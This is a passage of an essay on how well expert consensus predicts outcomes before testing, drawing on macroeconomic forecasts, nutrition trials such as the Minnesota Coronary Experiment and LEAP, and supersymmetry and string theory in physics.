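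Congdon rejects this defence in *The 364 Economists and the 1981 Budget* (2006). In his chapter for Booth's book, he compares changes in the budget balance with changes in demand and finds that the two were no longer related after 1980, while money growth still mattered. If so, the tax increases could hardly have done the damage. But the correlation would also be missing if looser monetary policy had offset tighter budgets. The government did cut interest rates from 14 to 12 percent along with the Budget, though it had raised them to 15 percent by October.

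The first point has held up worst, because inflation did fall, although by 1990 it was back at its 1982 level. On the second point, Nickell has the stronger argument about unemployment. The prediction of unrest is harder to judge. Riots broke out in several English cities that year, but Frank Hahn, one of the organisers, conceded that the strife he feared had not come. In *It was bold, it was brutal*, a press retrospective, he credits the "tolerance of the British working class", which resembles the excuses Tetlock's experts made. Whether a looser budget would have left Britain better off is still an open question, because Britain could not try both policies under the same conditions.

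### Forecasts of recessions and inflation

Economic forecasts have dates, so outsiders can score them. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) scored the average of private forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and counted 153. In April of the year before, the average forecast predicted only 5 of them. By October of the recession year, it still missed 35.

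False alarms were rare. In the 1,153 years without a recession, forecasters had predicted one only 8 times by the previous April. A predicted recession was therefore fairly informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. A prediction of growth was nearly uninformative, because recessions followed in 11.4 percent of the years for which forecasters expected growth, compared with 11.7 percent of all years.

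The International Monetary Fund did no better, missing 147 of the 153 recessions at the same point. It made the same mistake as private forecasters, so their agreement should not have made a reader more confident in either. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack timely data or good enough models, or may care more about avoiding the embarrassment of a false alarm than about being right. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that the problem is a lack of information. The count may be a little unfair to forecasters because it would leave out any recessions that governments saw coming and prevented.

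Economists faced another test in 2021, when prices began to rise quickly after the pandemic. Officials at the US Federal Reserve and many private economists called the rise "transitory". In March of that year the median Fed official expected 2.4 percent inflation for 2021, and in December expected 2.6 percent for 2022. On the measure the Fed forecasts, inflation was above 5 percent in both years, and the better-known consumer price index was rising at 9.1 percent a year in June 2022. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had warned of this early in 2021. In June 2022 he said that containing inflation would take about five years of unemployment above 5 percent. Within a year inflation had fallen to about 3 percent with unemployment still below 4 percent. The equation allows for this if people had kept expecting low inflation throughout, or if blocked supply chains had caused much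 of the rise. The "transitory" camp was partly right about the causes but badly wrong about the size and timing.

In October 2022, most forecasters expected a US recession. Economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey that month put the chance of one within twelve months at 63 percent on average, and a Bloomberg model put it at 100 percent. But the economy grew by almost 3 percent in 2023. One miss can't show that 63 percent was a bad estimate, though it does refute the estimate of 100 percent. After the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, the *Journal*'s average rose again, to 45 percent, and output still grew that year. Forecasters who had once rarely predicted recessions now gave high odds to some that didn't happen. Two or three cases are too few to show whether their judgement has improved.

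### Agreement that held up

Polls show that leading economists agree firmly on some questions. In 2012 the University of Chicago's business school asked about 40 economists from across the political spectrum whether returning to the gold standard would give the average American better results for prices and jobs. None said it would. Eighty years earlier, 20 eminent economists had called gold essential to recovery. The 2012 consensus is much better evidence, because in the meantime economists had compared dozens of countries that left gold at different dates and had changed their minds to fit the results.

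The panel was almost as united on Barack Obama's 2009 stimulus. In 2014, 36 of the 37 members who answered thought it had lowered unemployment. They agreed less on whether its benefits would exceed its costs. That depends on how the country would eventually pay for the spending, and comparing past years cannot settle it.

Economists have also given up an agreed view when the evidence turned against it. In a survey around 1990, 79 percent of American economists agreed that minimum wages raise unemployment among young and unskilled workers. David Card and Alan Krueger then compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which did not. Card and Krueger found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. Pennsylvania served as a control group, which macroeconomists usually lack. Others disputed the data, and the argument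 continues. When the Chicago panel considered a federal increase to 9 dollars in 2013, about a third expected it to make jobs noticeably harder to find and about a third did not.

These episodes are famous partly because experts failed in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often macroeconomists are wrong. But they do show that the weight agreement deserves depends on the question. Agreement deserves substantial weight when it concerns the effects of a policy that many countries have adopted, some of them for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects, and very little when it concerns the date of the next recession. When economists agree about a policy nobody has tried, an official should ask whether their estimates would still hold once people learned of the policy and changed their behavior. Lucas argued that even a model that fits all the past data may fail in that case.

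## Nutrition science and its large trials

Unlike macroeconomists, who can't randomly assign countries to policies, nutrition scientists can randomly assign people to diets, and they have done so with tens of thousands at a time. But official advice about food has often come before the trials or addressed questions that no trial has tested. Much of it rests on cohort studies, in which researchers record what people eat and then track who falls ill.

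### Why the feedback is slow and blurred

Heart disease and cancer take decades to develop, and few people fall ill in any one year, so only a very large trial can reliably detect a diet's benefit. Suppose 1 percent of people have a heart attack each year and a new diet prevents 15 percent of these attacks. In a five-year trial with 2,000 people on each diet, researchers should expect about 100 heart attacks on the old diet and 85 on the new one. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 14, so they could easily miss the benefit. Many participants also return to their old diets, which makes the benefit even harder to detect.

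Cohort studies can follow more people for longer, but people misreport what they eat. Healthy habits also tend to go together. Suppose vegetables have no effect on lung cancer, smokers get the disease 20 times as often as non-smokers, and 20 percent of people who eat many vegetables smoke, compared with 40 percent of those who eat few. The people who eat many vegetables will then have 44 percent less lung cancer than those who eat few. Researchers can correct for smoking by comparing smokers with smokers, but not for habits they haven't measured.

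To get answers sooner, researchers often measure a substitute outcome, such as blood cholesterol, that changes quickly and should predict the disease. A substitute can mislead if it accompanies the disease without causing it, or if the diet also affects the disease in some other way.

### How the advice on fat began

In the 1950s the American physiologist Ancel Keys argued that saturated fat, found mainly in meat, butter and cheese, raises blood cholesterol and so causes heart disease. This became known as the diet-heart hypothesis. From feeding experiments Keys derived a formula for the change in blood cholesterol, in milligrams per decilitre:

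change in cholesterol = 1.35 × (2ΔS − ΔP)

Here ΔS and ΔP are the changes in the percentage of calories from saturated fat and from polyunsaturated fat, the main kind in corn and sunflower oil.

Evidence on the disease itself came largely from Keys's Seven Countries Study, which began in 1958 and followed 12,763 middle-aged men in 16 groups in the United States, Japan and five European countries. Groups that ate more saturated fat had more heart disease, with a correlation above 0.8. The main objection is that this correlation compares 16 groups rather than 12,763 individual men. The groups also differed in many ways besides fat intake, and Keys and his colleagues had not picked them at random.

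Experts gave advice on dietary fat before trials had tested it. In 1961 the American Heart Association told people who had survived heart attacks to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* points out that no randomised trial had yet tested the link between dietary fat and heart disease in such patients. In 1977 a US Senate committee extended the advice to all Americans, recommending that they cut total fat from about 40 to 30 percent of calories, saturated fat to 10 percent, and dietary cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day. The first Dietary Guidelines for Americans, in 1980, told people to avoid too much of all three. That same year a board of the National Academy of Sciences dissented, seeing no need for healthy people to restrict cholesterol.

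### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

In 1980 the results of a large trial of the diet-heart hypothesis, which Keys had co-led, were still unpublished seven years after it ended. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, reconstructed the trial from magnetic tapes, paper files and a forgotten master's thesis. From 1968 to 1973 the investigators randomly assigned 9,570 people in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home to one of two diets that looked alike. On the test diet, corn oil replaced much of the animal fat. Saturated fat fell from 18.5 to 9.2 percent of calories, and linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat, rose from about 3.4 to 13.2 percent.

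Keys's formula predicts that cholesterol will fall by 1.35 × (2 × 9.3 + 9.8), or about 38 points. Among participants who missed hardly any meals, it fell by 18 percent, or about 37 points from the average starting level. The prediction was almost exactly right for cholesterol, the substitute outcome. But the people on the test diet did not live longer, and there may have been more deaths among those over 65.

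The investigators published only part of this, in 1989. Anyone who counted the published trials in 1980 would have overestimated the support for the hypothesis, as happens in Nissen and colleagues' model.

Ramsden and colleagues also found that each 30-point fall in a participant's cholesterol was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of death. This much-discussed association is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two diets, because serious illness can lower cholesterol and the association was just as strong in the control group, whose diet had barely changed their cholesterol. The association remained when Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, two signs of frailty, but those measures may not capture every illness.

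The main objection to the trial is that it was too short. Participants stayed on the diets for 15 months on average, and only about a quarter stayed for a year or more. Nobody knows why the others left. The control diet also contained margarine rich in trans fats, which are harmful, but that should have made the corn oil look better. The Harvard nutritionist Walter Willett was unpersuaded by the re-analysis, and wrote in a response that reversing the move towards polyunsaturated fat would almost certainly do great harm.

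Ramsden and colleagues pooled the five trials that had tested this exchange of fats without other changes. Together the trials had 10,808 participants, most of them from Minnesota. One of the five, in Sydney, followed 458 men with recent heart trouble for a median of 39 months. According to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*, 17.6 percent of those told to eat safflower oil died, compared with 11.8 percent of the controls. The trial was small, and critics suspect that the test margarine contained trans fat. In the pooled results, deaths from all causes were 7 percent higher on the vegetable oils, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 percent lower to 27 percent higher.

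In trials of statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, deaths fell by about 10 percent for each 39-point fall in LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol. The Minnesota diet lowered total cholesterol by 26 points more than the control diet did, so someone who believes the hypothesis might have expected about 7 percent fewer deaths, which is within the diet trials' confidence interval. The diet trials are therefore evidence against a large benefit, but they were too small to rule out the modest one that the drug trials suggest.

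### Three claims with different records

The advice of 1977 put total fat, saturated fat and dietary cholesterol together, but the evidence on them has since diverged.

The largest trial tested advice to eat less total fat. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government study, assigned 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 to either a low-fat diet or their usual one and followed them for an average of eight years. In results published in 2006, the low-fat group had 3 percent less coronary heart disease, with a confidence interval from 10 percent less to 6 percent more. Defenders of the advice objected that the women had not changed their diets enough. Their target was 20 percent of calories from fat, but after six years they were only 8 percentage points below the control group. They had also cut both saturated and unsaturated fat, so their LDL cholesterol hardly changed. These are good reasons not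 to apply the result to saturated fat, but they don't justify the advice on total fat, since most people who follow official advice at home will get less help changing their diets than these women did. *A Clinician's Guide for Trending Cardiovascular Nutritional Controversies in 2026* describes how the guidelines' message changed in 2015 to replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat.

The most-cited summaries of the evidence on saturated fat come from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical trials. Its 2015 and 2020 reviews covered 15 trials with more than 50,000 people. People who cut saturated fat had 17 to 21 percent fewer cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and similar problems), depending on the edition, but there was little or no effect on deaths. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a critical review, objects that the benefit was no longer statistically significant when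 Cochrane's reviewers kept only the trials that had succeeded in lowering saturated fat. But a smaller set of trials gives a less precise estimate, so this doesn't show that the benefit is absent. A bigger worry is that most of the participants came from the Women's Health Initiative, which was designed to test the effect of total fat. Most likely, replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat prevents some heart disease, but the benefit is smaller and less certain than four decades of official advice suggested.

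The limit on dietary cholesterol did worst. Keys's full formula had a separate term for it:

change in blood cholesterol = 1.5 × ΔZ

Z is the square root of the number of milligrams of cholesterol eaten per 1,000 calories. Someone who eats 2,000 calories a day and cuts the cholesterol in their diet from 400 to 200 milligrams lowers Z from 14.1 to 10, which lowers their blood cholesterol by only about 6 points. In 2015 the government's expert advisers found no appreciable relationship between cholesterol in food and in the blood, and the new guidelines dropped the 300-milligram limit but still advised people to eat little cholesterol. Most foods rich in cholesterol are also rich in saturated fat, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in cohort studies.

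### The 2025–2030 guidelines

In January 2026 the US government issued the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. They keep the limit on saturated fat at 10 percent of calories, but they recommend full-fat dairy and list butter and beef tallow as options for cooking. They also call for more research on which fats are best for long-term health.

An advisory committee of nutrition scientists had spent two years preparing a report for these guidelines. The administration set the report aside, saying the committee had judged all the evidence through a "health equity lens", and commissioned its own reviews. *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* lists the committee's 56 recommendations. The government rejected 30, including the advice to replace butter with vegetable oil, and accepted 12 only in part. Christopher Ramsden, who led the Minnesota re-analysis,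 compiled the data for the new document, and Daisy Zamora, the re-analysis's second author, was one of the document's reviewers.

The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, a response from Harvard's school of public health, shows how hard the advice is to follow. Three recommended servings of full-fat dairy contain 17 grams of saturated fat and a tablespoon of butter adds 7, which together exceed the limit of about 22 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet. The response also quotes Deirdre Tobias, a member of the advisory committee, who criticised the lack of transparency about who wrote the guidelines and how they chose which topics to reopen. Others pointed to reviewers' financial ties to the beef and dairy industries. The American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026) supports the overall eating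 pattern, including the limit on saturated fat, but shares the concern about the process.

Official guidelines from any year don't reliably show what nutrition scientists agree on, because a government chooses who writes them, and that choice can change with an election even when the evidence hasn't. The 10 percent limit has survived both kinds of process, which counts slightly in its favour, though a limit can also survive because nobody wants to go to the trouble of changing it.

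### Peanuts and beta-carotene

Two other expectations about diet failed much more clearly. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until age three. No trial supported the advice, though it seemed reasonable to keep a dangerous food away from a baby's immune system. The academy withdrew the advice in 2008. That year researchers reported that 1.85 percent of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17 percent in Israel, where babies commonly eat peanut snacks.

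The LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) followed 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Half ate peanut regularly and half avoided it. At age five, 17.2 percent of the avoiders were allergic to peanut, compared with 3.2 percent of the eaters. At about age 12, the figures were 15.4 and 4.4 percent. The advice to avoid peanut had probably been causing the allergy. Parents knew which group their child was in, but doctors could check for the allergy directly by giving the children peanut under supervision. The trial's main limitation is that it left out babies who already reacted strongly to a skin test. The 2025–2030 guidelines tell parents of high-risk babies to ask about introducing peanut as early as four to six months.

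Beta-carotene is the orange pigment in carrots. In many observational studies, people who ate more of it, or had more in their blood, got lung cancer less often. Researchers then gave it to people as a supplement.

| Trial | Participants | Dose | Length | Lung cancer compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC, Finland (1994) | 29,133 male smokers | 20 mg a day | 5 to 8 years | 18% more |
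| CARET, United States (1996) | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers | 30 mg a day, with vitamin A | 4 years on average; stopped early | 28% more |
| Physicians' Health Study, United States (1996) | 22,071 male doctors, few of them smokers | 50 mg every other day | 12 years | No clear difference |

The trials show that the observational studies had not identified what protected people. They don't show that carrots are bad for smokers, because these doses are several times what people get from food. Vegetable eaters may have smoked less than the data showed, or something else in the vegetables may have helped. Experts also never agreed on beta-carotene as firmly as they did on fat, so the case is a better test of the evidence than of expert consensus.

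### Advice that held up

Folic acid, a B vitamin, prevents neural tube defects such as spina bifida, in which a baby's spine doesn't close properly early in pregnancy. Britain's Medical Research Council ran a trial with 1,817 women in seven countries who had already had an affected pregnancy. By 1991 there had been 21 more affected pregnancies among women who didn't get folic acid and 6 among those who did, a reduction of 72 percent, and the council stopped the trial early. These women were at unusually high risk and took a large dose, but a Hungarian trial soon found a benefit in women who had no such history and took a smaller dose in a multivitamin. There were no cases in 2,104 pregnancies with the vitamins and 6 in 2,052 without. The question suited a trial unusually well because each pregnancy's outcome was known within months and the researchers could count the defect itself.

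The case against trans fats is more instructive because no large trial has ever tested their effect on heart attacks. Manufacturers made these fats by hardening vegetable oil, and many people ate them in margarine that they had chosen over butter for their health. In 1990 Dutch researchers fed 59 volunteers different fats for three weeks each and found that trans fats raised LDL and lowered HDL, the form of cholesterol associated with less heart disease. In a cohort of 85,095 American nurses, the fifth who ate the most trans fat had 50 percent more heart disease over eight years than the fifth who ate the least. Some counties in New York State later restricted trans fats in restaurants. After three years, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen 6 percent further in those counties than in counties without restrictions.

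Each of these could mislead, but for different reasons. Feeding experiments don't depend on people's memories, and diners in a county with a ban didn't have to be health-conscious to eat less trans fat. This is the varied evidence that Miller asks for. Being wrong would also have done little harm, since nobody needs trans fat. In 2015 US regulators decided to remove its main source from the food supply.

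### How often cohort studies agree with trials

Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues at the University of Freiburg have paired cohort studies with randomised trials on many questions about diet to find out how often the cohort studies mislead. They divide the trials' risk ratio by the cohort studies' risk ratio, so 1 means perfect agreement. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials* (2021) covered 97 pairs and reported an average of 1.09. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 1.04.

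A reassuring average can hide errors in opposite directions. In the 2024 comparison, the ratio was 1.10 when the cohort studies had found a benefit and 0.88 when they had found harm or no effect. The trials tended to find smaller effects either way. Some of this is chance, because any group of results picked for being low will include some that were low by luck. But the same problem affects a reader who hears that a food is good for people, because the report usually starts from a favourable result.

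The share of pairs that agree depends heavily on how agreement is defined. In *Evaluating Concordance of Bodies of Evidence from Randomized Controlled Trials*, Beyerbach, Stadelmaier and colleagues (2021) found that for 88 percent of 49 diet questions, the two results differed by no more than chance would allow. Imprecise results meet that definition easily. Under a stricter definition, based on the conclusions the results would support, they agreed for 24 percent of the questions. The corresponding figure in the 2024 comparison was 15 of 79 pairs.

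*Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) matched trials with the most similar cohort study on the same question, forming 64 pairs from 35 trials and 31 cohort studies. The ratio between the paired results averaged 1.00, and 53 pairs showed no significant difference. But for outcomes such as getting a disease or dying, the trial and the cohort study found effects in the same direction in only 32 of 54 pairs, not much better than a coin toss. Many of these effects were probably close to zero, where the direction is mostly luck.

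Trial and cohort results differed most when the studies addressed different questions. Trials often gave people a vitamin pill, while cohort studies compared people with high and low blood levels of the vitamin. Pills may do nothing for participants who already get enough. In other pairs, the trial enrolled high-risk patients and the cohort study followed healthy people. Bias mattered too. The 2025 comparison rated about half the cohort results at high risk of bias, mostly because the researchers hadn't adequately controlled for other habits.

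These figures allow a rough estimate for a dietary claim that no trial has tested. The 2024 comparison implies that when cohort studies find a benefit, the ratio for a new question should fall between 0.86 and 1.39 in 95 percent of cases. If the ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and doesn't depend on the size of the effect, a cohort finding of 20 percent less disease has about an 85 percent chance of reflecting some benefit that a large enough trial would confirm. The typical benefit would be about 12 percent. For a cohort finding of 10 percent less disease, the chance is about 55 percent. These estimates may be too high for claims about a whole diet, because most of the matched questions were about vitamins and minerals, which are easier to measure and test.

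A consensus among nutrition scientists should make a claim more credible only if it rests on something besides cohort studies, such as the feeding experiments and county bans in the case of trans fats. A consensus that one food is harmful also doesn't show that its replacement is safe, so readers should ask what people are supposed to eat instead. For many years, the replacement for butter was margarine that was high in trans fat.

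## Theoretical physics beyond the reach of experiment

A nutrition scientist who doubts a cohort study can run a trial, given enough money, but some physicists can't run the equivalent experiment at any price. A theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, should make its most distinctive predictions at the Planck scale. That is roughly a million billion times the energy of the world's most powerful collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which smashes protons together at 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Physicists had to wait only a few decades for machines that could test some other predictions, and those cases show how well they judge theories before they can test them.

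### The Higgs boson and gravitational waves

In 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed that a field filling all of space gives elementary particles their mass. The field should have its own particle, the Higgs boson. Physicists accepted this only gradually. Giudice recounts in *Naturally Speaking* (2008) that in 1979 the theorist John Iliopoulos still thought elementary particles of this kind do not exist, and said several colleagues agreed. Agreement grew as experiments confirmed related predictions, including the existence of two heavy particles, the W and the Z, found in 1983.

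Before the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists already believed strongly in the general Higgs mechanism, because they could think of nothing else that fitted the data. But they put no particular trust in any one version of it, according to *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014). This was good judgement, since the evidence supported the mechanism and not the details. Stephen Hawking had bet against the boson's discovery and lost $100, Reuters reported.

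Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists argued into the 1950s about whether they were real. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dead stars circling each other, and over the following years the orbit shrank just as it should if the pair were losing energy to gravitational waves. Detectors in the United States recorded a wave directly in 2015. By then hardly any physicist doubted that the waves existed, and their confidence was based on the shrinking orbit as well as Einstein's equations.

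Both predictions came from theories that had already passed many tests and that theorists could not easily have adjusted if the predictions had failed. The standard calculations work only if the Higgs boson is lighter than about 700 billion electronvolts (GeV), and the LHC could search that whole range. In March 2012, *Supersymmetry phenomenology beyond the MSSM after 5/fb of LHC data* described finding nothing, not even the Higgs boson, as probably the outcome most people least expected.

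### Naturalness

Many physicists also expected the LHC to find new particles that would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. In quantum theory, short-lived "virtual" particles constantly disturb it and shift the square of its mass by about

shift = 0.03 × Λ²

Here Λ is the highest energy at which today's theory, the Standard Model, holds. The measured mass is 125 GeV, and its square is 15,625 GeV².

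| Λ | Shift (GeV²) | Shift divided by 15,625 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) | 30,000 | 2 |
| 10 TeV | 3 million | 190 |
| Planck scale | 4 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³² |

If the Standard Model holds up to 10 TeV, another contribution must cancel nearly all of the 3 million. For example, 3,015,625 minus 3,000,000 leaves 15,625. If the first number were 1 percent larger, the boson's mass would be 214 GeV. If the theory holds up to the Planck scale, the two numbers must agree to about 32 digits, with no known reason why they should. Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre wide.

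Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence. The Standard Model can stay natural only if something new appears near 1 TeV. The favourite candidate was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' effects cancel the shift at energies above their masses, so the partners can't be much heavier than 1 TeV.

Supersymmetry had other attractions. The lightest partner could make up dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together. In 1991 precise measurements at LEP, an earlier collider at the same laboratory, indicated that three of the fundamental forces become equally strong at very high energy if the partners exist. These arguments come closer to Miller's varied evidence than the support for most untested theories does. But they also allow partners far too heavy for the LHC to produce, so the expectation that it would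 find them depended mainly on naturalness.

Naturalness had a mixed record as a guide. Giudice describes one clear success, in which Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark before its discovery. His other successful examples apply the reasoning in hindsight. Theorists who allowed no more than 10 percent tuning had also wrongly predicted that the upgraded LEP collider would find supersymmetry.

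Naturalness failed worst for the energy of empty space. It implies that this energy should be enormous unless new physics appears at about 0.003 electronvolts, a scale that physicists have explored thoroughly without finding any. Many physicists had assumed that the energy was exactly zero for some undiscovered reason. In 1998 two teams used exploding stars to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe, and found that the expansion was speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a tiny energy, called the cosmological constant. A few cosmologists had argued for one earlier in the decade, but most were surprised. They accepted the acceleration within a few years because the two teams agreed and other measurements soon supported the result.

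The record of naturalness before the LHC opened was therefore too mixed to justify near certainty. Giudice acknowledged that the energy of empty space was a problem for the principle, and wrote in advance that the principle would fail for the Higgs boson if the LHC found nothing new near 1 TeV.

### What the collider excluded

The LHC has found no supersymmetric partner particles so far. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, reports that ATLAS, one of the collider's two largest experiments, has excluded partners of the gluon with masses up to 2.25 TeV, of the lighter quarks up to 1.7 TeV and of the top quark up to 1.23 TeV. These limits assume simple models of how the partners decay, and they are weaker if the partners have similar masses. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review by the other experiment, lists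 possibilities that have not been ruled out, such as partners of the muon and tau. An upgraded collider will extend the search.

But supersymmetry can survive these results if the partners are heavier. Dawid and Wells (2024) explain in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* that heavier partners require finer tuning. In a supersymmetric theory, the square of the Z particle's mass, 91 GeV, is roughly the difference between the squares of two partner masses. Those two squares have to agree to about one part in 11 if the partners are near 300 GeV, and to about one part in 1,100 if they are near 3 TeV. No experiment can determine how much tuning is too much. According to Dawid and Wells, most physicists are uneasy about fine-tuning, while a smaller group considers the idea meaningless and sees no reason to lower its confidence in supersymmetry.

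*The State of Supersymmetry after Run I of the LHC* (2013) conceded that theorists had been "mostly wrong about precisely how supersymmetry would appear". It still found good reasons to favour the theory, such as its correct prediction that the Higgs boson would be lighter than 135 GeV. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (2017), Giudice argued that the failure to find the right solution to the naturalness puzzle didn't mean the puzzle had gone away. He also recalled that when a colleague asked over breakfast in 2003 what the LHC would discover, the theorist Guido Altarelli answered that it would find the Higgs boson and nothing else.

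Dawid and Wells calculated how much the LHC's results should have changed a consistent reasoner's confidence in supersymmetry at fairly low energies. Confidence falls from 82 to 61 percent for an optimist about physical theorising, from 69 to 54 for a neutral observer, and from 22 to 19 for a pessimist. The drops are small partly because the light Higgs boson is evidence for the theory.

They are also small because Dawid and Wells assume that, if supersymmetry is true, the colliders had an even chance of finding nothing. They assign half of the prior to "split" supersymmetry, in which many of the partner particles are beyond the colliders' reach. Theorists developed that version from about 2003, after LEP had found no evidence of supersymmetry, and in doing so gave up on making the Higgs boson's mass natural. A reader who thinks split supersymmetry deserved a low prior might put the chance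 of finding nothing at 10 percent. The optimist then ends at 24 percent and the neutral observer at 19 percent.

### Bets on supersymmetry

Some physicists put their expectations in writing, so we don't have to rely on their memories of what they expected. At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, they bet on whether experimenters would detect a supersymmetric particle within ten years. The collider was late, so in 2011 they extended the bet by five years. According to NBIA (2016), the institute that hosted the settlement, everyone could change sides at that point, but few did. When the bet came due in the summer of 2016, the 20 who had signed "Yes" each owed a bottle of good cognac, to be shared among the 24 who had signed "No" (Quanta Magazine, *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac*, 2016).

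So 45 percent of this group backed supersymmetry by the deadline. That isn't a consensus, although people often describe the missing particles as a failure of consensus. Gerard 't Hooft, who gave naturalness its standard definition in 1979, doubted supersymmetry. He told Symmetry, a particle physics magazine, that the theory would itself require an explanation.

Some prominent theorists were more confident. The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek bet $1,000 in 2009 that the LHC would find a supersymmetric particle and conceded in August 2016, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016). In 2012 he staked a hundred chocolate Nobel medals on a similar bet with a 2019 deadline. David Gross, another laureate, lost a separate bet and said he would continue to believe in supersymmetry.

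These bets are only a rough measure of belief. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who lost a bottle, told Symmetry that he joined in because of the "jovial atmosphere". An experimenter who offered $1,000 against new particles described the wager in Science 2.0 as a kind of insurance, because he would either win the money or see a discovery. But the bets have a date and a definite claim, which most expressions of scientific opinion lack.

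### String theory and the no-alternatives argument

String theory has had no comparable test. In 1974 theorists found that one vibration of a string has the properties expected of a particle of gravity, but the theory became popular only in the mid-1980s, after others showed that it could avoid certain mathematical inconsistencies. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to derive the entropy of certain black holes, which physicists had already derived by a different argument.

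The philosopher Richard Dawid, a former physicist, has identified three arguments that lead string theorists to trust the theory. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critical essay, sets them out:

- Nobody has found another theory that does the same job.
- The theory unexpectedly explains things it was not designed to explain, as with black holes.
- Earlier theories in the same research tradition that had this kind of support later passed experimental tests.

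Dawid and colleagues turned the first argument into a theorem. It concerns rivals that fit everything known so far but predict different results for future experiments. Nobody knows how many rivals there are. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If there are few rivals, theorists are more likely to have hit on a theory that will agree with future observations.
2. If there are few rivals, a long search is also more likely to find none.
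3. A failed search therefore raises the probability that there are few rivals.
4. It thereby raises the probability that the theory is right.

The proof assumes that the search is relevant to the theory only through the number of rivals, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. (A later paper, *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), proves a version without the second assumption.) The conclusion holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain of it.

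Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80 percent chance that it has many. If it is 80 percent likely to be right in the first case and 10 percent likely in the second, its starting probability of being right is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 percent. Suppose also that a search for rivals is certain to fail if there are none and has a 50 percent chance of failing if there are many. After a failed search, the probability that there are no rivals rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one in three, and the probability that the theory is right rises to 33 percent. A failed search is about 1.6 times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong.

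Dawid and colleagues themselves acknowledge that theorists may have found no rival because the problem is too hard for them. In the example, suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable, in which case theorists would miss any rivals 10 percent of the time, or too hard, in which case they would miss them 90 percent of the time. The failed search then raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 50 to 77 percent, which is more than it raises the probability of the theory. Confidence in the theory would end at 60 percent for someone who knew the problem was manageable, but at 25 percent, almost where it began, for someone who knew it was too hard.

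### Replies to the argument

Physicists have often failed to imagine the theory that later replaced their own. In the nineteenth century almost all of them thought that light needed a medium, the ether, because every other wave they knew had one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls theories that nobody has thought of yet unconceived alternatives. A field can reduce the risk of missing them by supporting people who look for rival theories, but if few people have looked, their failure to find a rival is weak evidence that none exists.

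Carlo Rovelli helped to found loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival to string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he rejects the premise that string theory has no alternatives, and adds that any theory has none if we make the right assumptions. String theorists usually want one theory of all the forces, whereas loop quantum gravity aims only to describe gravity. Whether it counts as a rival therefore depends on whether the forces have a common explanation, which is unknown.

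Rovelli also argues that string theory has lost credibility "dramatically" because expected discoveries did not arrive. He is right that it should have lost some, since finding supersymmetry would have raised confidence in the theory. But the loss should be modest because, as Dawid and Wells note, string theory doesn't seem to require supersymmetric partners light enough for the LHC to detect.

The argument from earlier successes is the most important of the three because only it might show whether theorists are good enough at finding rival theories. The discovery of the Higgs boson supports it. But *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects that Einstein checked general relativity against the orbit of Mercury while developing it. The success of theorists who had such feedback is weak evidence of how well others do without it.

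Philosophers also disagree about how much the theorem achieves. Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only if one chooses implausible prior probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that priors that make the effect significant are reasonable in a field with a record of success. van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who already doubts that a theory can gain support without observations.

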